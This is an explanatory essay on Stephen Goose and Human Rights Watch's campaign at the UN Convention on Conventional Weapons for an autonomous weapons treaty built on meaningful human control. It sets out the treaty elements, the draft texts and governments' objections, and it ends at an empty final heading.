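# Stephen Goose on meaningful human control and the elements of an autonomous weapons treaty

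## Who Stephen Goose is and what the Geneva talks were about

Stephen Goose, usually known as Steve, is an American disarmament campaigner. From 2002 to April 2024 he directed the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates human rights abuses. For roughly the second half of that time, he and his colleagues pressed governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 at the United Nations in Geneva, where the member states of the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet. Goose wanted the treaty to keep the use of force under "meaningful human control", which requires a person to have enough understanding, time and power to decide on a use of force and answer for it.

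He had worked on several weapons agreements before this one. According to his Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Stephen Goose*, he joined the organisation in 1993 after working as a US congressional staffer and as a researcher at the Center for Defense Information. He then had a central part in a 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, a 2003 protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. His longest commitment was to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which he chaired from 1997 to 2024. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, which received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year of the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Goose also created its Landmine Monitor, through which non-governmental groups check whether states keep to the treaty. The profile is an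 employer's account of its own director, so it is more reliable on his posts and dates than on his personal influence.

The two protocols on that list belong to the CCW, so Goose knew the forum well when it took up autonomous weapons, and he drew on that experience. At an informal CCW meeting in April 2015, a Professor Jensen reminded delegates of century-old proposals, later abandoned, to ban submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms. Goose (2015), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, replied that the bans of the previous twenty years were more instructive. He began with blinding lasers, which the CCW had banned preemptively despite strong early opposition.

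His latest documented post is arms campaigns director in the larger Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, which replaced the division he had run. He used that title in June 2024, when he told a Mine Ban Treaty panel that campaigners had worked for more than a decade towards a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Goose, 2024, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines Presentation for Mine Ban Treaty Panel*). That November, Sister Denise Coghlan passed on his greetings at a landmine conference in Cambodia that he could not attend (Coghlan, 2024, *ICBL Closing Statement*).

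### Who spoke for whom

Three people from Human Rights Watch recur in the records of the Geneva talks, and they had different jobs. Goose led the Arms Division and spoke for Human Rights Watch itself. Mary Wareham was the division's advocacy director from 2012 to 2024. She also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded, until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. In the coordinator's role she spoke for the whole coalition. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who also teaches at Harvard Law School, did much of the legal work. Human Rights Watch's *Bonnie Docherty* credits her publications with helping to shape the arguments for a new treaty. (The coalition's age varies with the source. The current profiles of Goose and Wareham have it starting in 2012, while an older version of Human Rights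 Watch's *Stephen Goose* has 2013, the year of its public launch.)

They divided the work at the first formal session, in November 2017. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Wareham (2017) addressed the delegates for the coalition and told them that some of its member organisations would speak next. Docherty and two of her Harvard students took notes on the debate, which Wareham (2017) used in *Report on Activities*, the coalition's account of the session. Goose spoke the following week at a side event with Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel prize with the landmine campaign, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The three gave the coalition's verdict on the session and its advice on how to reach a ban.

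Human Rights Watch also made its own statement during the session, on 15 November, but the published text doesn't name the speaker. The speaker referred to "our Campaign Coordinator", which suggests the speaker wasn't Wareham but doesn't establish that it was Goose. It is safest to credit a text like that to the organisation. The subject of a speech doesn't establish who gave it either, since Goose gave the 2015 statement on the law of armed conflict although law was Docherty's field.

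His colleagues have been more visible lately. Human Rights Watch (2025) quoted Wareham on the outcome of the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, which officials from 96 countries attended in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) published a photograph of Docherty delivering a statement to the Geneva talks on 1 September 2026.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

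Armed drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which flew over Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen in the 2010s, can take off, fly to a chosen point and land without a pilot's hand on the controls, but a person makes the final decision whether to fire on a target. A drone would be an autonomous weapon if it searched an area by itself, compared what its sensors detected with a stored description of a target, and fired when the two matched, even if it flew no better than a Reaper.

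Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots*, an essay that the organisation lists among Goose's articles with the date January 2017, makes the same contrast. It also gives the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. These are the definition's two "critical functions", and selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it.

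The two kinds of weapon sometimes differ only in a setting. South Korea placed sentry guns along its border with the North. Their sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers judge the threat and decide whether to shoot. One of the developers said that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake.

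Other weapons are harder to classify. Ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. The Dutch government described its own, the Goalkeeper, as an automatic system whose operators watch it continuously and choose how much to leave to the machine. In the essay, "automatic" means that a weapon follows fixed commands in a structured setting, while "autonomous" implies that it is free to determine its own actions in an open one. A landmine is therefore automatic, since it only reacts to a trigger. An American anti-ship missile then in development did not fit clearly into either category. A human operator chose the target at the start, but the missile was designed to then fly several hundred miles out of contact and identify the enemy ship on its own. The US Department of Defense called it "semi-autonomous".

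Human Rights Watch (2018) proposed a way around such cases in a statement to the Geneva talks in April 2018, for which the published text again gives no speaker. It urged governments to define the category by its "lack of meaningful human control" instead of spending their time on acceptable technology. Campaigners also use the phrase "fully autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that lacks such control. Under this definition, the same missile-defence gun could fall inside the category or outside it, depending on how much its crew can still see and stop. The organisation reasoned that the CCW exists to restrict objectionable weapons, so its members should describe those weapons. A sceptical government could fairly answer that this definition settles part of the argument in advance, because anyone who accepts it has already agreed that human control is what matters. Goose gave a similar description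 in an interview with Euronews in December 2021, saying that the weapon itself would select the target and "decide when to pull the trigger".

When the formal talks began, the usual view was that such weapons did not yet exist. "Most acknowledge that fully autonomous weapons do not currently exist," Human Rights Watch wrote in the 2017 essay, though it did not say how many governments agreed, and it expected the capacity to build them within years rather than decades. The United States had said in November 2015 that there was "broad agreement" on the point, but this view depended heavily on what counted as such a weapon, and the United States had expressly excluded remotely piloted drones, precision-guided munitions and defensive systems. The defence analyst Scharre (2017) was more careful in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, telling delegates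 that no nation had said it would build autonomous weapons, but that the technology already made them possible for simple missions. Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected at the same session to confining the discussion to future technology. The formal talks began without a working definition, which most states agreed would be a useful next step.

According to the 2017 essay, autonomous weapons appealed to militaries because combat was getting faster and more distant, radio links were vulnerable, and soldiers were expensive. Proponents added that machines do not tire and might strike more precisely than people, with fewer soldiers at risk. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law of armed conflict requires. It also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing that no commander could have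 foreseen, and whether a machine should have the power to take a life at all.

### How the CCW works

The CCW, in force since 1983, consists of a short general treaty with separate protocols attached. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the general treaty covers matters such as how states join and how they can negotiate further protocols. The five existing protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. They cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

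A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* for March 2025 lists 128 members, of which 111 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants. But all members must agree before the convention can gain a new protocol, so a government can block one that it could have declined to join.

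That power rests partly on habit. A United Nations record of the preparations for the second review conference, held in 2001, contains a proposed statement by the conference president that in CCW negotiations "no decisions have been taken by vote". But Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, noted that the rules of procedure for that year's review conference allowed votes in a number of situations, including a challenge to a president's ruling. The convention's own article on new protocols requires only that states adopt them "in the same manner as this Convention", without using the word "consensus". For the expert talks on autonomous weapons, however, members put the requirement in writing in the 2018 mandate, which required the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

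Members meet every year, and every five years they hold a larger review conference, which can set the direction of future work. According to United Nations guidance on the meetings, non-governmental organisations may attend as observers. Goose and his colleagues could address the delegates, hold briefings and lobby in the corridors, but they could not take part in decisions or submit working papers, which only states may do.

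### The talks from 2014 to 2021

Autonomous weapons first came before a multilateral body in May 2013, when a UN special rapporteur asked the Human Rights Council for an immediate moratorium on them. CCW members agreed later that year to take up the subject. They held informal meetings in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. The first two drew more than 85 countries and lasted nine days in total.

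The formal stage began with the fifth review conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016 with Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan as president, according to its United Nations final document. Members decided there to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was open to every CCW state despite its name. The decision, reproduced in United Nations (2017), gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and named the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as its chair.

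Half of those days never took place because members had fallen behind on their dues. The CCW's president postponed the April session to August and then cancelled it. Brazil owed by far the largest share and had paid nothing since 2010. It settled its debt later in the year, and the experts met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with 86 countries taking part. Brazil called for a ban for the first time at that session.

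The group kept meeting over the next four years and drew up non-binding guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. According to UNODA, France chaired the sixth review conference from 13 to 17 December 2021. Governments there considered whether to negotiate a treaty, and they were still working on that question in 2026. The expert group held its final session that summer, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the November review conference "a decisive moment" for opening negotiations. Days before the conference, the organisation repeated the appeal in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

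Three disputes recur in these years, and Human Rights Watch (2017) raised all of them in its statement to the first formal session. The first is over what a treaty should contain. Human Rights Watch asked for a protocol, by the end of 2019, that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and it wanted governments to work out how much human control other weapons need. The second is over whether something short of a treaty would be enough. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct, and Human Rights Watch judged such measures "clearly inadequate". The third is over whether the CCW can produce a treaty at all when any member can block one. Three days into the session, the organisation's speaker told the delegates, "I am pained to have to say that the CCW is failing."

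## What Goose and Human Rights Watch wanted in the treaty

### Why a person should decide

In April 2018 Docherty told the Geneva delegates why Human Rights Watch wanted people to keep control over the use of force. Her speech, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), proposed defining autonomous weapons by their lack of such control.

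Docherty began with the moral objections. Compassion sometimes stops a soldier from killing civilians, and a machine has none. She also argued that letting a machine decide to kill undermines the victim's dignity, because it cannot appreciate what a life is worth. Goose told Euronews in December 2021 that such weapons crossed "a moral line". He had legal and security objections too, and thought any one of them justified a ban. In his view, it would not matter how accurate the weapons became. Governments that do not share the moral intuition would want to compare a machine's record with that of soldiers, who can be frightened or vengeful as well as compassionate.

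The legal argument depends more on what machines can do. In a briefing for the 2021 review conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that it can be hard to tell a combatant from a civilian. Fighters often wear no uniform. A soldier in uniform may be wounded or trying to surrender, and is then no longer a lawful target. To recognise this, an attacker may have to read a face or a tone of voice, or know something about the local culture. An attacker must also weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and a small change in the facts can change the outcome, so the organisation thought that nobody could program a machine in advance for every case.

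This objection applies better to software that follows hand-written rules than to software that learns from examples, and it could weaken as the technology improves. Docherty also made an argument that did not depend on the technology. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a question-and-answer paper dated February 2020, Docherty wrote that even if machines could replicate human judgment, the law "is designed to be implemented by humans".

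Her other reason in 2018 was accountability. She told the delegates that it would be "legally difficult and often unfair" to hold a person responsible for a robot's unforeseeable actions. Human Rights Watch accepted in its January 2017 essay that a commander who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime. But if the weapon attacked them unexpectedly, the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer would all probably escape punishment. A court might still blame the commander for launching an unpredictable weapon. It would then have to decide how much the commander should have known, and a rule on human control could supply the standard for that decision.

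### From a ban to a ban with obligations

The same essay, which has no byline to confirm that Goose or Wareham wrote it, favoured a complete ban over regulation. The organisation reasoned that a ban would be clearer and easier to enforce, leave less room for rival interpretations and attach more stigma to the weapons. Under regulation, governments could still acquire autonomous weapons and might then use them illegally.

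That ban was already meant to preserve human control. By 2018 Human Rights Watch was calling a requirement for meaningful human control the "equivalent" of a ban. In March 2019 Wareham delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), which called for a treaty that would both prohibit weapons lacking such control and "enshrine the principle" that states should maintain it.

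Goose described the combination more exactly that August in Human Rights Watch's *'Killer Robots': Russia, US Oppose Treaty Negotiations* (2019), saying that both "prohibitions and positive obligations are needed" so that people always have meaningful control over systems that select and engage targets. A prohibition forbids a kind of weapon, while a positive obligation here requires states to keep the permitted weapons under control. Yet he ended the statement by saying that the public expected "nothing less than a legally-binding ban treaty".

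Goose and Docherty were listed as speakers at the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' Geneva briefing on 13 November, *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019), where the coalition planned to present possible elements of a treaty. A week later, Human Rights Watch's *Ringing the Alarm on Killer Robots* (2019) still called for negotiations "to ban the weapons". The public wording did not broaden until August 2021, when Human Rights Watch (2021) asked for a treaty "to prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. The December briefing used the phrase "prohibitions and regulations", but Goose, speaking to Euronews that month, still wanted "a pre-emptive ban".

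Human Rights Watch called throughout for a ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, but it widened the treaty it proposed. In 2017 it asked governments to work out how much control other weapons needed, and from 2019 it proposed treaty rules for them. It also added a ban on systems that target people. It kept using the word "ban" even after its proposal included other rules.

The essay's complaints about regulation seem to apply to the new obligations as well. Docherty addressed this in her question-and-answer paper, writing that the obligations would cover weapons that are acceptable in design but that someone could still use without proper control, and would not create exceptions to the ban. That answers the worry about loopholes, but the treaty loses some clarity, because an inspector can find out whether a government owns a forbidden weapon more easily than whether an operator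 had enough time to think.

A requirement for human control governs how armies use weapons but leaves governments free to build and stockpile them, so it is not quite the "equivalent" of a ban. For this reason, Human Rights Watch also wanted to forbid development and production.

### The treaty elements

Docherty and her law students at Harvard prepared the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). They grouped the factors that governments and experts had already connected with human control.

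The decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings and the weapon, including what it might identify as a target, and have enough time to deliberate. The technological components concern the weapon, which should be predictable (it operates as people expect) and reliable (it does so consistently). It should also send relevant information to the operator, who should be able to intervene after activating it. The operational components limit a mission's duration, the area it covers, the types of target the weapon may attack, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

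None of these components is enough alone. In the 2020 paper, Docherty gave the example of an operator who only switches a weapon on, which would not count as meaningful control. But she gave no formula for combining the components, and left governments to decide which ones a treaty should require.

The treaty would begin with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force". Docherty chose those words instead of naming a technology so that the rule would cover unforeseen inventions and apply to police as well as armies. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) found that, in September 2020, most delegations that addressed what humans should control spoke of weapons systems instead.

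The treaty would also bar states from developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Docherty's example was a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because machine learning had shaped its decisions or because it could change critical settings without a person's permission. A second prohibition would cover weapons that select people as targets, even under meaningful human control. Such weapons have to represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and Docherty thought that killing on that basis violated human dignity. In November 2019 this ban was described as something the treaty "could" contain, and the 2020 paper included it in the proposal.

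The positive obligations would apply to every other weapon that selects and engages targets. States might have to make sure that operators understand a system before activating it, set minimum standards of reliability, or confine missions to a certain area and time. Docherty expected existing missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome to meet the treaty's requirements. They rely on sensors, so the treaty would cover them, but they shoot at munitions within tight limits and a person can override them.

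### Two invented munitions

Two hypothetical flying munitions illustrate where these rules would apply. Both search an area for anything that matches a stored target profile and dive at it. One spends 20 minutes searching 2 square kilometres for tanks, and the other spends 12 hours searching 500 square kilometres for people.

If one civilian an hour entered each square kilometre after launch, fewer than one would arrive on average during the tank-hunting munition's flight (2 square kilometres × ⅓ hour ≈ 0.7), compared with 6,000 during the people-hunting munition's flight (500 square kilometres × 12 hours). What the people-hunting munition's operator knew about the area at launch would be badly out of date by the end of the flight.

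The general obligation covers both munitions. The ban on targeting people would make the one that hunts people illegal, even if it searched only 2 square kilometres for 20 minutes with its operator watching. If its owner reprogrammed it to hunt tanks over the same 500 square kilometres, that ban would no longer apply, because the target profile would describe a vehicle, even though tanks have crews. The positive obligations would apply instead, and their limits on area and duration would probably rule the mission out. The 2019 paper gives no numbers, so negotiators would have to decide whether to set the area limit at 5 square kilometres or 50.

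The tank-hunting munition could be legal, but only if its operator knew whether its sensors might mistake a tractor for a tank and whether civilians were nearby. If its software could rewrite the target profile in flight without permission, the munition could fall under the prohibition on uncontrollable weapons despite its small search area.

Someone would also have to judge whether 20 minutes was too long. Human Rights Watch told governments in May 2025 that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before", because they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage at that moment. A tank could stop beside a school bus in the nineteenth minute. An operator who saw this and could call off the attack would have far more control than one who had lost contact at launch.

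### The objection that "meaningful" is too vague

A commander can't tell from the word "meaningful" whether that 20-minute search is legal, and a government might reasonably hesitate to expose its soldiers to punishment under such a vague standard. The United States has preferred the wording of its 2012 policy directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

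There is a good case for the American wording. A crew defending its ship from a missile has seconds to act, while the planners of a strike may have days, so it makes sense for the standard to vary. A person can also exercise judgment by choosing the target and the weapon carefully, even if they can't steer the weapon afterwards. If a treaty required "control", militaries might add a manual override to a weapon that hits its target more accurately without one.

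Docherty replied in 2020 that "judgment" refers to thinking, while "control" also includes the ability to act on it. Under a judgment standard, an operator might assess an attack conscientiously, launch it, and then be unable to stop it when civilians walked into the area. She preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it sets a general standard that does not change with the context.

She answered the objection about vagueness by saying that law often relies on such terms. A commander can be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under his or her "effective command and control", and other rules turn on "effective control" or "overall control". Courts, legal commentaries and government practice gradually settle what the words mean. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation*, a 2020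 report the clinic published with Human Rights Watch identified legal or policy precedents for each proposed treaty element.

Her examples also show that a legal standard can take decades to settle. International courts have disagreed since the 1990s over whether "effective" or "overall" control is the right test of when a state is responsible for an armed group it supports, but a weapons designer needs an answer before production starts. The components are a better answer to the objection than the analogies, because an engineer can build to a limit on flight time or a minimum level of reliability. Vagueness is also a poor reason to prefer the American phrase, since "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful".

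Human Rights Watch did not insist on the word "meaningful". Docherty said in 2018 that the involvement of people mattered more than the wording. *Areas of Alignment* reports that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke in September 2020 used the term "human control", but only about half of those referred to "meaningful human control", which might explain her flexibility.

### What reached the draft text

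From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as governments commented. It describes elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. The draft replaces "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American wording with the campaigners' "control".

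Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In May of that year, Human Rights Watch had objected to the emphasis on context. Its speaker recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but that states that had them then used them in towns.

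Much of the 2019 proposal survived under the new name. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, says states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out alone. They should also ensure that the system can't significantly change its mission, including through machine learning, without a person's involvement, and that someone can deactivate it in time. A person should assess the legal obligations. These measures closely match the operational and technological components, and the draft also combines prohibitions with requirements, as Goose had asked in 2019.

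Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a November 2024 version of the text would have prohibited the use of systems operating without context-appropriate human control. The weapons law group Article 36 (2025) welcomed an early draft for both requiring such control and prohibiting the use of systems without it. The December text kept the requirement but dropped the explicit prohibition. The prohibitions it does contain cover systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that armies cannot use lawfully, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

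Human Rights Watch told the group that these prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. A government could infer such a ban from the draft by reasoning that compliance requires human control and that systems incapable of compliance are illegal, but another government could reject that conclusion.

The organisation also wanted to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. It largely succeeded, as the draft again included all four qualities by July 2026, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's comments on the text in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

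It had no such success with weapons that target people. Under the draft, the hypothetical munition that hunts people would be illegal only if a government accepted that armies could not use it lawfully or could not anticipate and limit its effects. It is hard to see how anyone could anticipate and limit those effects over 500 square kilometres for 12 hours, but the state that owned the munition would make that assessment.

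The ICRC wanted an outright ban on systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, because it thought they would put civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers at serious risk in almost any realistic battle. That wording is nearly the same as the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 treaty that Goose campaigned for. The ICRC also asked governments to restore a limit allowing only targets that are military by nature. This would include tanks but exclude a bus that carried soldiers in the morning, since it may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

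Docherty supported agreement even without these additions. On 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. She said a ban on targeting people and references to human rights law, which would matter for police use, "can wait for negotiations".

Two days later the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. The December version would have required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that they could not use lawfully. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The loss was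 substantial for Human Rights Watch because the 2019 proposal would have barred governments from developing and producing forbidden weapons as well as using them.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair later told the review conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but said Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened the text.

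## The case for existing law and guiding principles, and Goose's objections

Wareham (2020), in *Statement on Options for the Way Forward, CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, told the Geneva delegates that the choice of response depended on whether existing international law was sufficient once people lost control over the use of force. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom maintained that it was. Israel was less categorical but saw no reason to hurry.

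### Existing law and weapons reviews

The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper for the first formal session, argues that the law of war binds states and people. The person using a weapon, rather than the weapon itself, must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether civilian losses would be excessive, and may not use the weapon if he or she expects excessive losses. Homing missiles have steered themselves to targets for many years, and no one has ever required them to make legal judgments.

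This is a good answer to the complaint that machines cannot weigh civilian harm, provided the commander knows roughly what the weapon will encounter. It works less well for the hypothetical munition that hunts people, because its commander would be weighing the risk to civilians who had not arrived yet. The United States could reply that the law already forbids launching a weapon with such poor information. But no existing rule fixes how much uncertainty is too much, so each commander, or each army, would have to decide that alone.

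Governments also pointed to weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and it reviews certain autonomous systems before formal development and again before fielding. Its lawyers generally ask whether the weapon is illegal in itself, for instance because any use of it would strike civilians indiscriminately. The review cannot settle most questions about targets, because they depend on the facts of a particular operation.

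The munition that hunts people might well pass such a review if its owner planned to use it against isolated military camps. A rifle passes in the same way, since its legality also depends on where the soldier points it. But reviewers can only apply existing rules, and none of those rules states how much control a person must keep. Each government also reviews its own weapons, and Wareham recorded that delegates in 2017 raised questions about how open the process was. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) called a universal, mandatory review procedure "superfluous" and proposed instead that more states join the 1977 protocol.

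The UK Ministry of Defence (2017) told two non-governmental groups in a letter that existing law was sufficient, and that lethal autonomous weapons could not satisfy it and were therefore very probably illegal already. It added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Britain defined these weapons as systems that understand "higher level intent" and choose their own course of action without depending on human oversight. It would seem to lose nothing by agreeing to ban such systems. But a munition that compares sensor readings with a stored profile does not understand intent and so falls outside the definition, which means the letter's assurances did not cover the weapons that most worried campaigners.

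The American paper maintained that states are accountable for what their forces do and people for their own decisions. It also conceded that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die, and that commanders are judged by what they knew at the time. Both rules are fair to soldiers, but they leave Human Rights Watch's worry about accountability largely unresolved, because an unpredictable weapon would cause more deaths that count as accidents.

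In a statement that August, Human Rights Watch (2018) tried to use existing law to argue against those who defended it. The Martens Clause, in the preamble of the CCW, applies where no specific treaty rule does, and appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The organisation read it as a duty to consider the moral implications of new weapons. Russia replied in its 2021 paper that these principles could not be the "sole sufficient condition" for a ban. Both can be right, because a duty to consider the moral case against a weapon does not determine how strong that case is.

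### Whether autonomy makes attacks more precise

The United States made the fullest humanitarian argument for autonomy in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). More accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. A bomb of about 200 pounds, under development in 2018, would use radar and infrared sensors to search for, classify and rank targets. Guns that shoot down incoming rockets give a commander time to consider a response instead of firing back at once. Software can also search hours of surveillance video and might find civilians analysts would have missed. The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

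Russia added in 2021 that autonomy could reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes or mental state. Israel's deputy representative, Maayan, told the 2019 annual meeting that the weapons might be more precise and reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians (*CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*).

But much of the American evidence is about guidance, whereas the dispute was about who selects the target. A laser-guided bomb flies to a spot that someone has marked with a laser. Russia (2018) listed such bombs among munitions "controlled by a human operator", outside its working definitions. Video analysis informs a decision that a person still makes. Human Rights Watch's treaty would not have restricted either, and Docherty expected missile defences to comply with it.

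The small bomb that classifies and ranks targets is a better example. The American paper does not compare how civilians fare when such a weapon selects the target with how they fare when a soldier does, which is the comparison that matters. The machine might do better than a soldier against tanks in open country, but that would be weak evidence of how it would do against people in a town.

### The missing definition

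Russia complained in 2018 of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because states had neither working examples of the weapons nor an agreed definition. The Guardian's *UK, US and Russia among those opposing killer robot ban* (2019) reports that a British defence ministry spokesperson said a ban was premature because there were no agreed characteristics. In an April 2018 statement excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the United States admitted that it was among the governments still trying to understand the issue. Maayan argued that only incremental progress was responsible because there were "more unknowns than knowns".

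This argument has some merit, because a ban written too early might cover a ship's missile defences or miss a design that nobody had imagined. But Russia also wanted to exclude existing systems, however autonomous, and to keep drones out of the talks. Under that approach, governments would not regulate a weapon before it was built, because it was too speculative, or after it entered service, because it was an existing system.

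Opponents of a ban also disagreed about whether to negotiate a definition. Russia and Britain wanted one, while the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed identifying the weapons' characteristics "rather than negotiating a 'definition'". Governments could have settled the definition during treaty negotiations, when they would have known what it was for.

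### What the guiding principles require

In August 2018, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts reached its first substantial agreement, a list of ten "possible guiding principles". States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. People must retain responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure accountability, including by operating the systems within a "responsible chain of human command and control". States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, in accordance with their existing obligations. They should consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and build risk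 assessment into design and testing. They should also consider how the technology might help with complying with the law. The remaining three principles advise against attributing human qualities to the technology, protect its peaceful uses, and endorse the CCW as an appropriate forum.

In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Under this principle, such interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, and its extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

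None of the ten principles of 2018 requires a person to control the selection of targets or the decision to attack. The word "control" occurs only once, in the phrase about the chain of command. An officer who launched the munition that hunts people, lost contact with it and accepted responsibility for the result would arguably satisfy the principle on human responsibility. The same report noted that responsibility "could extend to" intervening in a weapon's operation, but only as far as possible or feasible. Its chair's summary, which the group did not negotiate line by line, went further, recording that delegations generally regarded human control as a core concept.

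The principles were loose enough for governments with different ideas to accept them. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, Israel's Segev (2019) located human judgment throughout development, testing and planning, and thought an operator should restrict a weapon's area or time of operation if the law made that necessary. In its commentary on the principles, the United States (2020) said autonomous functions could be used to engage specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon. Russia accepted the need for human control in 2021 but wanted each state to choose its form. It agreed that limits on targets, duration and area, similar to the operational components in the campaigners' treaty, could make the weapons more predictable, but it rejected an international rule imposing them.

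### Declarations, a framework and codes of conduct

In 2017, France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration and code of conduct that were more ambitious than the principles everyone accepted. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported the proposal, according to Wareham. The 2018 report describes a declaration that would have affirmed "the necessity of human control" and included provisions on accountability, transparency and technology review.

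Governments can agree on a declaration faster than on a treaty, without ratification or a precise definition. A declaration might also attract military powers that would never join a ban, but that support did not materialise. According to Wareham's account of the 2017 meetings, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures.

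Two years later the German and French foreign ministers, Heiko Maas and Jean-Yves Le Drian, persuaded at least 16 colleagues to endorse "developing a normative framework". Ministers could endorse this phrase without deciding between more informal guidelines and a treaty, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked which of the two it meant.

In 2021 Portugal suggested a compendium of the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons, and the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct. A compendium could have helped governments that have few military lawyers, and might have exposed gaps in the law, though it could not have filled them. The American proposal was a real change from the US position in 2017. Russia had not moved as far, and in September 2021 it still thought it "premature" to discuss negotiating rules of conduct.

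### The objections to voluntary measures

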